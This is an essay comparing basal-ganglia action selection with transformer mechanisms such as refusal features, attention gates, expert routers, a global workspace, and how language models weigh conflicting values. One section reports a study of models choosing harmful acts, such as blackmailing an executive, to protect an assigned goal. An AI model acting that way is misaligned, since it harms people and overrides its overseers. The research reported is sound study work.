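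This is similar to how the S-Inhibition Heads steer other heads away from a name. If the heads stop copying a fact, that fact can't contribute to the answer. In Gemma, then, the features that affect refusal also partly control how the heads copy facts, so recognition could both weaken the refusal and let the model use the facts it needs to answer.

This gate is less complete than the robot's. Steering reduced the attention without eliminating it, and the effects were subtler in the larger Gemma. The researchers also used a steering signal about twice as large as the normal residual stream. The unknown-entity feature acts early, at the name, and nobody has shown that Claude's "can't answer" features, which promote the apology directly, do anything similar.

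### How to tell them apart

The Batkin dialogue can't settle the question, because the model has no fact about Batkin for a gate to block. A better experiment would be to take the Jordan dialogue, where the model normally answers, and turn up the "can't answer" features to the level they reach for Batkin, then compare the logits of "Basketball", of another sport such as "Tennis", and of "I", the first word of the apology. The attention patterns would have to be free to change.

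They would also need to strengthen the answer without strengthening recognition. Amplifying the features for Jordan would not work, because those features activate the "known answer" group, which turns off the refusal. In the robot, that would be like raising an action's salience instead of its motor command. Amplifying the later features that promote particular sports would avoid the problem.

These invented logits show what each mechanism predicts:

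| Condition | "Basketball" | "Tennis" | "I" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer about Jordan | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal turned up, outvoting | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| Refusal turned up, outvoting, support for sports doubled | 12 | 4 | 9 |
| Refusal turned up, closed gate | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusal turned up, closed gate, support for sports doubled | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If the refusal only outvotes the answer, the sports keep their scores, and a strong enough answer can still win. A closed gate instead makes those scores collapse, so the apology wins with a score of only 1. Extra support for a sport then makes no difference if the researchers add it before the gate.

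Probabilities would not distinguish the two cases, because the probability of "Basketball" falls in both. Researchers would also have to hold the final rescaling of the residual stream fixed, as Nguyen and colleagues do. Otherwise, a large contribution from the refusal could shrink every logit and look like a gate.

A mixed result is quite possible. If attention heads copied less from Jordan's name, "Basketball" might fall from 6 to 3, while "Tennis" stayed at 2 because the word "sport" still supported it. Repeating the experiment with the "unknown name" features would help show which group of features was responsible.

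Looking for the answer inside the model would be less conclusive. *Broken Symmetry in LLM Refusal* (2026) describes a model that was instructed to withhold an answer. The model never gave the answer, but a simple decoder recovered it perfectly from the model's activity at the position where the refusal began. The answer would be readable there whether it was outvoted or blocked by a gate in the last few layers. Not finding it there would be more informative, because that would suggest that the fact had never reached that position from the name.

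### Refusing harmful requests

Claude's refusal of harmful requests depends on detecting a danger, whereas its refusal about Batkin was already on and persisted because nothing turned it off. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, the model refused because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, though it will advertise either product separately.

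The researchers traced the connections between features across many prompts to see how such refusals work more generally. Features for particular dangers, which respond mostly to ordinary text, activate broader features for harmful requests, which respond mostly in dialogues. The broader features then activate refusal features in later layers. Feature sets built only from the model's activity on pretraining text contained very few refusal features. The researchers suggest that a model first learns about many separate kinds of harm and that later training connects them to a general response.

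Across 200 varied harmful prompts, several dozen features consistently influenced refusal, and they fell loosely into several groups by meaning. Lindsey and colleagues take this as a sign that the mechanism is more complicated than a single yes-or-no classifier.

Ferrando and colleagues cite earlier work by Arditi and colleagues, which found that a single direction in the residual stream mediates this kind of refusal. The two findings may be compatible, because many features can add to the stream along overlapping directions, and their total could look like one signal. A common direction would show where the contributions add up, but not that one component produces them all.

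In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, Swain and Dutta (2026) found that, in the five models they tested, other features can suppress some of the features refusal depends on. Inhibition therefore matters in this kind of refusal too, but it weakens a refusal that is off until a harmful request triggers it.

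## Whether a transformer contains a central selector

A central selector would have to resolve many kinds of conflict. Head 10.7 responds to repeated words and Claude's default refusal responds to unfamiliar names, so neither would resolve other kinds. The best candidates are therefore the parts of a transformer that handle many kinds of signal.

The four tests for distinguishing selection mechanisms can be applied to each candidate: whether it receives input from all the competitors and acts back on them, whether it can be removed, whether it closes routes, and whether those routes are closed by default.

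### Attention that learned to gate

The basal ganglia may also control working memory, which holds information briefly while a task requires it. In models, clusters of neurons in the prefrontal cortex store the information, and the basal ganglia and thalamus control access to them. An input gate determines whether new information enters memory and which cluster stores it. An output gate determines which stored information affects the response.

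In *Transformer Mechanisms Mimic Frontostriatal Gating Operations* (2024), Traylor, Merullo and colleagues tested whether a transformer without built-in gates would learn to work this way. Their co-author Michael Frank developed the Go/NoGo model. The team adapted a task that researchers use to study this kind of gating in people.

The task has two memory registers, each holding one symbol. Every item consists of an instruction ("store" or "ignore"), a register and a symbol, and the model has to answer whether the symbol matches the one in that register. Suppose register 0 holds A. For "store, register 0, B", the answer is "different", and B then replaces A. If the next item is "ignore, register 0, C", the answer is again "different", but B stays in the register. A model that only checked whether the symbol had ever been stored in that register would be right about 80% of the time.

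The transformer had two layers with two attention heads each, and no feed-forward blocks. The researchers picked a version that answered every test question correctly and examined how it did so. Its first layer gathers each item's instruction, register and symbol at one position. Its second layer attends back to the item that last changed the register in question.

The keys that the second layer matches against its query reflect both the instruction and the register. Items marked "ignore" received 0.4% of the second layer's attention, and items marked "store" received 86.8%. Keys for the relevant register received 92.5%, compared with 3.3% for the other register.

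To test whether the keys caused this, the researchers replaced the key of the stored item the model needed with the key it would have had if its instruction had been "ignore", leaving everything else unchanged. Attention always moved away from the item. When they instead changed the register in the query, attention always moved to the symbol last stored in the other register. No change to the query made the model attend to an ignored item. Traylor and colleagues therefore describe the keys as input gates and the queries as output gates.

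Training doesn't always produce these gates. The researchers trained 20 more models from different random starting points, and all answered at least 94% of the questions correctly. Five had perfect scores, and three of those quickly learned to respond correctly to both kinds of intervention. Some of the imperfect models scored as low as 49% on the interventions, so they probably relied on other strategies.

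### Can attention withhold anything?

Seol (2026) argues in *The Giant Hippocampus* that ordinary attention has no equivalent of the basal ganglia's gate. Attention ranks earlier items in the same operation that retrieves them, so no independent control circuit can withhold an item, release it or change access to it in response to reward. Seol also argues that a longer context only gives a model more to look up, whereas working memory protects selected items from interference.

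The first part of this argument seems too strong. Traylor and colleagues changed an item's key without changing the content that the head would copy from it, so the control signal can be separated from what it controls. The robot model of the basal ganglia similarly separates an action's salience, which corresponds to the match between query and key, from its motor command, which corresponds to the copied content. If an ignored item has a weight of 0.004, doubling its content raises its contribution only to 0.008, which is still almost nothing, whereas a better match with the query would raise the weight enough for the content to have an effect.

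The small transformer also protected stored symbols from interference fairly well. In the brain models, a closed input gate keeps information out of memory, whereas the transformer keeps the ignored symbol but gives it a key that the queries don't match.

Seol's point about withholding is harder to answer. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so lowering the weight of one token raises the weights of others, and the head can't retrieve nothing. It can come close by attending to a token that has little to copy. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that a conventional model directed an average of 46.7% of its attention to the first token of the text. Researchers call this an attention sink, and a common explanation is that attention not needed elsewhere must still go to some token.

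The attention weights in a single head form something like a small central selector. Every earlier position supplies a key, a softmax compares how well the keys match the current position's query, and the resulting weights scale what each position contributes. An experimenter could replace these weights with equal ones and leave the content intact. But the routes from these positions aren't shut by default, because positions that match equally well get equal weights.

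Each attention head separately selects where to copy from. If two heads copy information that favours different words, both contributions go into the residual stream.

### Gates that engineers build in

Some transformers do have a separate gate on attention. Qiu and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a number between 0 and 1:

gated output = head output × σ(*x* · *w*)

Here *x* is the rescaled residual stream at the current token, and *w* is a set of weights the model learns for that head. The sigmoid function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026), which uses the same kind of gate, points out that the gate leaves the attention softmax unchanged and controls only how strongly each head contributes, so a head can retrieve something and still add almost nothing to the stream.

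These gates were mostly shut in the trained models. With one gate per head, the average gate value was 0.17, and the share of attention on the first token fell to 7.3%. With a separate gate for each dimension of a head's output, the figures were 0.12 and 4.8%. This supports the idea that attention sinks substitute for a gate, since heads put little attention on the first token when a gate could reduce their output.

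Qiu and colleagues also compared versions of the gate in models with 15 billion parameters. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better:

| Gate on each dimension of the output | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No gate | 6.026 |
| Separate values for each head | 5.761 |
| The same values for all heads | 5.801 |
| Separate values, but never below 0.5 | 5.900 |
| Fixed values that ignore the input | 5.917 |

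Preventing the gates from closing below 0.5 removed about half of the improvement, so being able to shut a route matters. Sharing gate values between heads had a smaller effect but still made the model slightly worse, which does not support the idea that heads benefit from common control.

The researchers also report that multiplying the output by a learned signal worked better than adding one, but the additive version used a different function in place of the sigmoid. When the multiplicative version used that function too, its perplexity was 5.822, almost the same as the additive version's 5.821. The advantage may therefore come more from the sigmoid, which can bring a gate close to zero, than from multiplication.

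These gates resemble release by disinhibition in that they scale routes, most are nearly shut at any moment, and an experimenter could hold one open without adding anything to the head's own output. But each gate depends only on the current state of the residual stream and acts on one head. Opening one doesn't close another, and nothing compares the heads' outputs. The gates therefore don't select among heads. The basal ganglia would be similar if the cortex chose the action and they only released it.

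Mixture-of-experts models have a small built-in component, called a router, that selects which parts of a layer to run. Each of these layers has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, instead of one. The router scores the experts for each token and runs only those with the highest scores. The larger models that Qiu and colleagues tested had 128 experts and ran eight for each token, so they used about 2.5 billion of their 15 billion parameters at a time. Seol describes a simpler design, the Switch Transformer, which sends each token to a single expert.

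The router is the candidate most like a central switch. It ranks the experts on a single scale, and the experts it excludes compute nothing, so they have no output to amplify. An engineer could replace the router with another rule and leave the experts intact. The experts are also off by default, although this involves no inhibition, because the model doesn't run them.

The router calculates each expert's score from the residual stream instead of receiving it from the expert. This difference is minor, since the robot's saliences also came from sensor readings and drives rather than from the actions. The more important difference is that the experts compete for computing time rather than for the next word. All eight selected experts add to the residual stream, where some may favor one word and some another, so outvoting still settles any conflict between them.

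Engineers also train routers in a way that makes them unlike a selector of actions. Qiu and colleagues included a load-balancing term, which encourages the router to spread tokens evenly over the experts, whereas an animal has no reason to spend equal time feeding and escaping. Seol adds that the experts are usually copies of one template with different learned weights, so they can specialise without being different kinds of system. Each mixture-of-experts layer also has its own router, so no single router chooses experts for the whole model.

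### Parts that act on every word at once

A selector could also act late, on the candidate words. Just before computing the logits, the model rescales the residual stream, which carries every component's contribution. Some neurons regulate the model's confidence through this rescaling, and *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* calls them entropy neurons.

In GPT-2 Small, the entropy neurons write almost entirely along about 12 of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. This makes the stream larger, so the rescaling, which divides the stream by a measure of its size, shrinks everything else in it. To test this, researchers replaced each neuron's activity with its average, once with the rescaling free to change and once with it held fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, the two results were about the same. For the entropy neurons, holding the rescaling fixed removed much of the effect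 of replacing their activity, and in some cases nearly all of it.

The rescaling step receives every contribution and acts back on all of them, so it meets the criterion for a shared component. But a selector must also compare the competitors, and the rescaling step shrinks every candidate by the same factor, so it cannot favour one. The entropy neurons regulate the competition without deciding its outcome, which makes them more like the control pathway in the 2001 model of the basal ganglia than like its selection pathway.

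The same paper describes token frequency neurons, which can change the order of the candidates. They raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency in general text. If a neuron adds 0.2 times the log frequency to each logit, a common word with a log frequency of −4 loses 0.8 and a rare word with a log frequency of −10 loses 2, so the common word gains 1.2 relative to the rare one. When a model is very uncertain, its predictions tend towards these general frequencies, and the neurons adjust how closely the predictions match them. This bias towards common words does not depend on which components support either candidate in the current sentence.

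### The shared workspace

Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988, describes the brain as a collection of specialised processors that mostly work in parallel and without awareness. Information that enters a shared workspace becomes available to all the processors, but the workspace can hold only a small amount at a time, so information has to compete to enter. If a transformer has such a workspace, whatever controls entry to it could be a central selector.

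*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) reports something similar in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each token in the vocabulary, Gurnee and colleagues calculated the direction in the residual stream that, averaged over many contexts, makes the model more likely to produce that token now or later. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and together they account for no more than 10% of the variation in the stream. The directions carry coherent content from a little over a third of the way through the layers until shortly before the end.

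Only some of the model's behaviour depends on this content. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, but still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue it.

The workspace seems to have a limited capacity. When the model read lists of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had read were present in the workspace at a time, and new words displaced older ones. When a list changed from one category to another, the old category disappeared within a few words. Related words were less restricted, because a list of animals also brought in animals that the model had not yet read.

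The researchers also looked for a sharp choice between competitors. In sentences such as one about a sister who has always wanted to visit a certain country, they replaced the country's input vector with a mixture of two countries' vectors. In the early layers, activity followed the proportions of the mixture. From about the layer where the workspace begins, activity was close to that for one country or the other, and it switched abruptly when the proportions crossed a threshold.

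The abrupt change resembles the clean switching that Redgrave and colleagues expected of a good selector. But it appeared in the residual stream as a whole, and the workspace directions differed only in showing it somewhat earlier. A series of layers that each amplify small differences could produce the same result without a shared selector.

In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They objected that an early draft did not demonstrate competitive, all-or-none entry into the workspace. The mixture experiment partly addressed this objection. A further test found that holding a concept in mind made the model moderately worse at arithmetic, which suggests competition for a limited resource, but they say it remains unclear whether the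 limits resemble human ones.

They also describe a suppression experiment in which the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and was told to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the later workspace layers made the model less likely to say "France" under both instructions. Removing it from the early workspace layers had little effect when the model was told to name the implied country, but made it say "France" about five times as often when it was told to name a different one. An early representation of a word can therefore help to suppress that word, just as an early prediction of a word helps head 10.7 suppress it.

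None of this identifies a selector. The workspace holds content that has already been selected, and Gurnee and colleagues say they have not found the mechanism that lets it in. They did find attention heads that relay the content from one position to later ones. Ablating the 1% of heads best suited to relaying content reduced the rate at which the model reported an artificially injected concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its top next-token prediction at only 5% of positions. There is no evidence that these heads also compare the content they relay.

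A signal outside the workspace can still affect the model's output. For example, the model tracks the number of characters in a line to determine where to break it. This count normally stays outside the workspace, but it enters when someone asks for the number. The workspace boundary therefore doesn't block signals as a closed gate does in the robot model.

These are the results for all the candidates:

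| Candidate | Receives from and acts on all competitors | Removable | Closes a route | Shut by default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights in one head | Yes, for earlier positions | Yes | Almost | No |
| Gate on a head's output | No | Yes | Almost | Mostly |
| Expert router | Yes, for one layer's experts | Yes | Yes | Yes, without inhibition |
| Final rescaling and entropy neurons | Yes, but without comparing them | Yes | No | No |
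| Workspace | Not shown | Partly | No | Not shown |

The candidates that compare competitors do so only within a small part of the network. No candidate both receives input from all the components that promote rival answers and controls which of them may contribute. Present evidence suggests that a transformer contains many local selectors that add their outputs to a shared sum, and that the output softmax and sampling procedure then select among words. Researchers have traced only part of what happens in large models, so findings about the mechanism that controls entry to the workspace could still change this conclusion.

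### Layers, loops and learning

Some objections to the comparison apply no matter which part of the transformer is proposed as the selector. Dehaene and Naccache consider the near absence of self-sustained activity a key difference between transformers and brains. A transformer only responds to input, so a single pass has nothing like the tonic firing or the thalamic loop of the basal ganglia.

Successive layers can serve the same purpose as successive moments in time. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied an unrelated sentence, the workspace contained "nine" in some layers and "seven" in later ones. A component that lowered the same score on every pass would have much the same effect as tonic inhibition, so default suppression doesn't need ongoing activity. But a single pass still can't prolong a close competition.

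Another objection is that models of the basal ganglia give each action its own channel, whereas features in a transformer overlap. Dehaene and Naccache note that the workspace directions run through the same units that carry everything else. Suppressing one feature can therefore disturb another. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.2, subtracting 3 along one also lowers the projection onto the other by 0.6. Attention is no more precise, because a head's weight for a position scales everything the head copies from that position.

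The simplicity of the brain models may partly explain the contrast. Humphries proposes that each basal ganglia output neuron influences many actions, which would make real channels overlap too. Dehaene and Naccache cite recordings from the prefrontal cortex that suggest overlapping codes, although they think the brain probably also evolved specialised cells for its workspace. Overlap makes it harder for either system to suppress one option without affecting others, but it doesn't rule out a selector.

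The two systems also learn differently. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a transformer, calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error. This is far more detailed information than the bursts and dips of dopamine in Frank's model provide.

Different learning rules can lead to similar mechanisms. Traylor and colleagues trained their models to predict the answers, without anything like dopamine, and some of the models learned to gate. In many of these, the error fell sharply at about the time they began to pass the gating tests. Traylor and colleagues compare this drop with earlier work by Frank and Badre, in which people who discovered a gating strategy also improved suddenly.

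Dopamine affects moment-to-moment switching as well as learning, whereas a trained transformer's weights normally stay fixed while people use it. Entropy neurons can adjust the transformer's confidence from one token to the next, but they respond to the text rather than to a reward.

Generating text creates a loop that a single pass lacks, because each new token becomes part of the input for the next one. Dehaene and Naccache accept that this links the workspace's present contents to past and future output. Attention also gives later tokens access to the internal states of earlier ones, but only from lower layers to higher ones. A result computed in layer 9 for one token is available to layer 10 and above for later tokens, but it can reach layer 3 only if the model includes it in the text it generates.

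Writing can therefore take over some of the workspace's role. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the most active workspace directions, the model became much worse at school maths problems that it had to answer immediately, but it did substantially better when it could write out its reasoning first. The loop also gives each word choice wider effects than it has within a single pass. Once the model has written "France", every layer can use that word in computing the rest of the text, while an unwritten alternative remains only in the internal states that later layers can still read.

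## What each arrangement implies when values conflict

When an assistant is asked to comment on a bad poem, honesty may support one reply and kindness another. The assistant's reply depends on whether a selector picks one value to control the response or the influences of all the values add up.

### Values that bid for decisions

Shard theory is an account of how people develop values, and its supporters expect trained AI systems to develop them in the same way. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner published it in 2022 on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), describes shards as influences on decisions that form through rewarding events and become active in particular contexts. If a friend's smile is rewarding, for example, the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such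 as the decision to tell a joke. This creates a friendship shard that affects later decisions in similar situations.

Pope and Turner describe shards as combining through a kind of bidding. In their example, a child who has learned to like juice has a juice shard that bids for plans likely to lead to juice, and perhaps against plans that aren't. Other shards bid on the same plans, and the child's final plan has to be coherent.

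The neuroscientist Stephan Guyenet had already used the word "bids" for signals to the basal ganglia in his book *The Hungry Brain*, which the blogger Scott Alexander quoted at length in *Guyenet On Motivation* (2018). Guyenet's example is the lamprey, a parasitic fish. Each region of its pallium, the forerunner of the cerebral cortex, handles one behaviour, such as tracking prey or fleeing, and sends a bid to the striatum. The more valuable the behaviour is to the fish, the stronger the bid. The striatum selects the strongest bid, and the basal ganglia stop inhibiting that behaviour. A reader of the shard theory essay noticed the resemblance and suggested that Pope and Turner had arrived at the idea independently, so the shared word doesn't show that they took it from Guyenet.

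In Guyenet's account, each bidder stands for one behaviour. Alexander's *Toward A Bayesian Theory Of Willpower* instead describes three processes that compete to determine what a person does: a tendency to stay still, a learner that repeats whatever has brought the most reward, and conscious judgement about the right thing to do. Only the first is tied to a single behaviour. All three supply evidence to the basal ganglia, which weigh it much as the brain weighs ambiguous sights and sounds.

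Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about the brain, instead thinks the cortex comes up with one thought or plan at a time and the striatum helps judge how good it is. In his account, base and noble motives are two kinds of plan rather than two bidders, and a conflict between them ends when the person finds a way of thinking about one plan that makes it more attractive. Alexander thinks the difference between base and noble motives matters more than this account implies.

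Guyenet and Alexander also disagree about dopamine. Guyenet writes that more dopamine lowers the threshold for every behaviour. Alexander objects that healthy people are nearly always doing something, and that drugs such as Adderall mainly help with tasks that take effort, such as writing a term paper. His quick guess is that dopamine represents confidence, so a confident judgement in favour of writing the paper could overcome a strong tendency to do something easier.

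Because the arrangements have different kinds of bidder, they differ in whether bidders can form coalitions. In the lamprey, each bidder has its own behaviour, so no two can support the same one. Shards can, because a friendship shard and an ambition shard might both favour going to the same party.

Shard theory leaves open how the bids combine. *A framework and open questions for game theoretic shard modeling* argues that the theory has no way to quantify its concepts, which makes any particular explanation hard to disprove. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* finds that the theory's emphasis on context fits some kinds of learning, such as conditioning, but that the theory doesn't address top-down influences in the brain. A commenter on that post adds that people choose explicit goals through a separate process. If so, something closer to a central selector might settle part of the competition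 between human values.

### Cheese or corner

Turner later supervised a study of a small neural network that seems to have two competing goals. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that another team had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right-hand corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner instead.

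The researchers collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner separate at some point. Always predicting that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model was right 82.4% of the time using only the distance from the corner to the cheese and the distance from the fork to the cheese, the latter measured both in steps and in a straight line. The straight-line distance mattered even after the researchers controlled for the number of steps, so the network was more likely to go to cheese that was close on the screen, even when it was many steps away. This fits shard theory's claim that context activates goals.

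About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 grids, and the researchers found 11 that tracked the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in these grids with activity from another maze. The network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 activations at this stage was often enough to send the network to a new spot. Moving the actual cheese worked better, so the network must have other ways to track it that the researchers had not found.

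Mini and colleagues also calculated how the network's activity differed with and without the cheese. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a similar pattern for the corner drew the network towards the corner, but subtracting that pattern did not keep the network away. Subtracting the cheese pattern and adding the corner pattern at the same time produced both effects, which surprised the researchers because they had expected the two changes to interfere.

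The combined result suggests that the two goals are at least partly separate, but it doesn't show how the network resolves a conflict between them. If each pattern added a fixed amount of support for its target, adding and subtracting it should have had opposite effects, unless the network's tendency to move toward the target was already at its maximum. Subtracting the cheese pattern also seems to have stopped the network from detecting the cheese, rather than reducing its tendency to move toward cheese it detects. The network is also not a transformer, and its two goals are places in a maze.

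### Value conflicts in language models

Some safety tests give a language model a goal that it can protect only by doing something harmful, such as blackmailing an executive. Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, reduced this conflict to a choice between two letters. One letter meant carrying out the harm to keep the goal, and the other meant refusing and losing it. For each combination of goal and harm, they asked Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to choose, and calculated

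margin = logit of the letter for harm − logit of the letter for refusal

They also asked the model to compare goals in pairs, saying which would be worse to lose, and harms in pairs, saying which was more severe. From the answers they gave each goal a position on a scale of importance and each harm a position on a scale of severity. The order on these scales matched 99% of the comparisons between goals and 98% of those between harms. The researchers then tested a simple rule:

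margin ≈ constant + effect of the goal's importance − effect of the harm's severity

This rule explained more than half of the variation in held-out margins. Under the rule, a more important goal shifts the margin by the same amount whatever harm it is paired with.

If a winning value shut out the losing one completely, then once refusal had won, making the goal slightly more important wouldn't change the margin until the goal became strong enough to win. The additive margin therefore suggests that the losing value still affects the margin. But Jaipersaud and Creager averaged each margin over several wordings of the same conflict, which could make an abrupt switch look gradual. A central selector that measures the difference between two saliences would also produce an additive margin. Because the researchers studied the model's outputs, they can't say which parts of the network do the adding.

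In *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs*, Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched six language models for attention heads whose activity distinguished, for example, honest answers from dishonest ones. In one of the models, fewer than 3% of heads did this with more than 80% accuracy for each of honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness.

They then almost silenced the 15% of heads that best distinguished each value, and had another language model judge the answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share of honest answers fell from 61% to 14%, compared with 41% when they silenced the same number of random heads. Helpful answers fell from 85% to 34%, compared with 77% for random heads. The results for harmlessness were less clear. On one test of a smaller Llama model, silencing random heads did more damage than silencing the chosen ones.

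Silencing the heads for honesty, harmlessness or helpfulness also weakened the other two values, because many heads served more than one. In most heads that honesty and harmlessness shared, the directions for the two values were roughly at right angles, so a push along one would barely affect the other. In a few, the angle was between 90 and 120 degrees. At 120 degrees, a push of 1 towards honesty is also a push of 0.5 away from harmlessness. This is a small sign of conflict within single heads, but Ma and colleagues tested each value separately, so they did not observe how the model resolves a conflict.

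Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, did study conflicts between values. He trained probes on a model with about one billion parameters to detect six kinds of moral concern, such as care and authority. He then trained 15 more for dilemmas that set two of these concerns against each other, as when a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. Each probe gives a direction in the model's activity, and he measured how much each concern contributed to the dilemma's direction.

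The two concerns contributed almost equally. The first had an average share of 0.486, where 0.5 would be an even split, and its share was between 0.40 and 0.58 in 14 of the 15 pairs. This suggests the model had not settled the conflict in favour of one concern. But the two concerns together explained only about 12% of the dilemma's direction, compared with about 4% for concerns that weren't involved. Each direction also came from a set of 20 dilemmas, so an even split could hide dilemmas that the model had resolved in opposite ways. Most importantly, the model was only reading the dilemmas and did not have to choose.

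### Three against two and two

Suppose three values affect the assistant's reply about the poem. Honesty supports saying plainly that the poem is bad, with a strength of 3. Kindness and caution each support softening the criticism, with a strength of 2. The numbers are invented.

A central selector that picks the strongest value chooses honesty, so the assistant answers plainly. If the values instead vote on replies, the softened reply wins 4 to 3. This example doesn't establish that a central selector ignores coalitions or that distributed competition respects them.

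However, a central selector can choose between actions instead of values. It would then add up the support for each reply and compare the totals, and softening would again win by 4 to 3. The robot model of the basal ganglia worked this way. Its actions competed, and hunger and fear only contributed to their salience.

Mutual inhibition doesn't guarantee that a coalition will win either. If each value inhibits both of the others, honesty wins because kindness and caution also weaken each other. If only values that support different replies inhibit each other, there are two stable outcomes, and the result can depend on which side was active first. Once honesty is active at 3, it can suppress kindness and caution, which each have a strength of only 2. But if kindness and caution are both active first, they inhibit honesty by a total of 4, which is more than its strength of 3. If all three start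 from zero and follow the simple equations for mutual inhibition, honesty wins.

Whether several weak values can together outweigh a strong one therefore depends on whether values or actions compete, as well as on whether selection is central. If a model acted on several weak values over a strong one, that would rule out a selector that picks the strongest value, but not a central selector that picks among actions.

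### Removing and adding a value

The following predictions come from the arithmetic of the models. None of the studies above tested them. The table starts from the same strengths of 3, 2 and 2. The last column applies both to outvoting and to a central selector that adds up the support for each reply:

| Change | Strongest value controls the reply | Reply with the largest total wins |
|---|---|---|
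| None | Plain | Softened, 4 to 3 |
| Remove kindness | Plain | Plain, 3 to 2 |
| Remove honesty | Softened | Softened, 4 to 0 |
| Add a value of 1.5 that favours plain speech | Plain | Plain, 4.5 to 4 |
| Add four values of 0.3 that favour plain speech | Plain | Plain, 4.2 to 4 |

If the strongest value controls the reply, removing a losing value should not change the choice. It could still make the choice more decisive, as removing thirst further reduces the inhibition of feeding in the 2001 model of the basal ganglia. If the values on each side add their support and the larger total wins, removing a value on the losing side still can't change the choice, but removing a weak value on the winning side can. Removing kindness is therefore a useful test, because it changes the reply only if support adds up.

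The test may be hard to run in a language model. Ma and colleagues found that the heads for different values overlap, so removing the heads for kindness might also remove some of the heads for honesty. Other components might also compensate for the removed ones, as they do when researchers remove heads that copy a name. Reducing kindness in small steps and measuring the logits for the two replies at each step may work better.

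The two arrangements also differ when a value is added. If the selector picks the strongest value, a new value has no effect on the choice until its strength exceeds 3. If support adds up, several values with a strength of 0.3 can together change the result. For example, a developer who trains a model to mildly prefer brevity might find that it gives blunter criticism, although brevity never decides a reply alone.

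A person's values may also affect whether they try to remove one of those values. *A Broad Picture of Human Values* suggests that some shards can bid against plans that would eliminate them, as when people object to changing a part of their personality that they like. Usually no shard bids to keep a crippling fear of spiders, so a person may choose therapy to get rid of it. If bids add up, other values that favour keeping a weak value could help it survive. A selector that follows only the strongest value would not protect a weak one in this way.

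### Weakening the selector

A central selector that inhibits too weakly lets losing options through, as the robot's did at high dopamine levels. An assistant with a similar fault might mix a harsh verdict on a poem with reassurance that contradicts it. If the selector inhibits too strongly, no option gets through, and the assistant might give no opinion at all. Either fault would affect every conflict the selector handles.

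Mutual inhibition has many links that can fail separately. If honesty at 3 competes only with kindness at 2, full-strength links keep honesty at 3 and reduce kindness to zero. If each link carries only half the sender's activity, honesty settles at about 2.7 and kindness at about 0.7, so kindness affects the reply again. A fault in these two links would not affect a conflict between, say, caution and curiosity.

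Pure outvoting has no selector to weaken, but a language model that chooses its words through softmax has something similar. If the totals of 4 and 3 are logits, the model softens its criticism 73% of the time. Halving both logits reduces this to 62%. Because every word passes through the same softmax, a single fault that shrank the logits would affect every conflict, even in a model without a selector between values.

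### Near ties

Suppose the total for softening is 3.1 and the total for plain speech is 3. A selector with clean switching would make the assistant soften every reply. If the total for softening fell to 2.9, every reply would be plain. With softmax and random sampling, the same change would lower the share of softened replies only from about 52% to about 48%.

An abrupt change in behaviour would still be weak evidence for a central selector. A language model that always picks the token with the highest logit would also switch completely from one token to another, even if many components had contributed independently to each token's logit. A mixed reply wouldn't rule out a central selector either, because the basal ganglia models select less cleanly when strong competitors are closely matched.

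Once an assistant has written "I'm afraid this poem", those words become part of its input and make a critical continuation more likely. Each reply might then be clearly plain or clearly soft, while the proportion of plain replies changes gradually with the strength of honesty. Researchers would need to sample many whole replies to see this.

A selector with a threshold might also respond to a near tie by releasing neither option. Jaipersaud and Creager provide a way to separate this from a deliberate refusal. They split the rate of harmful actions into two parts:

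rate of harmful actions = share of responses that resolve the conflict × share of those that choose harm

If a model resolves the conflict in only 20% of its responses and chooses harm in half of those, its harm rate is 10%. A model that always resolves the conflict and chooses harm one time in ten has the same rate but a much weaker preference for harm. In the simulated workplaces, the harm rate was low mostly because of responses that never resolved the conflict. This isn't good evidence for a threshold, because the rate fell further when the model had to discover more of the facts itself, and it may often not have reached the choice.

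### What a losing value leaves behind

If honesty is selected and every other value's route to the output is completely closed, the reply should match that of an assistant that never learned kindness. Kindness could still be detectable inside the model, since suppressed content often remains there. If the values' effects are added together, kindness should affect the reply even when honesty has the larger effect, for instance by making gentler words more probable.

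A typical reply to the poet might be "The rhymes are forced, but the second verse has a lovely image in it." Adding up could produce this sentence by mixing some kindness into an honest reply. A central selector that made a new choice for each phrase could also produce it, by selecting honesty for the first half and kindness for the second. A trace of kindness somewhere in a long reply is therefore not enough to show which arrangement produced it.

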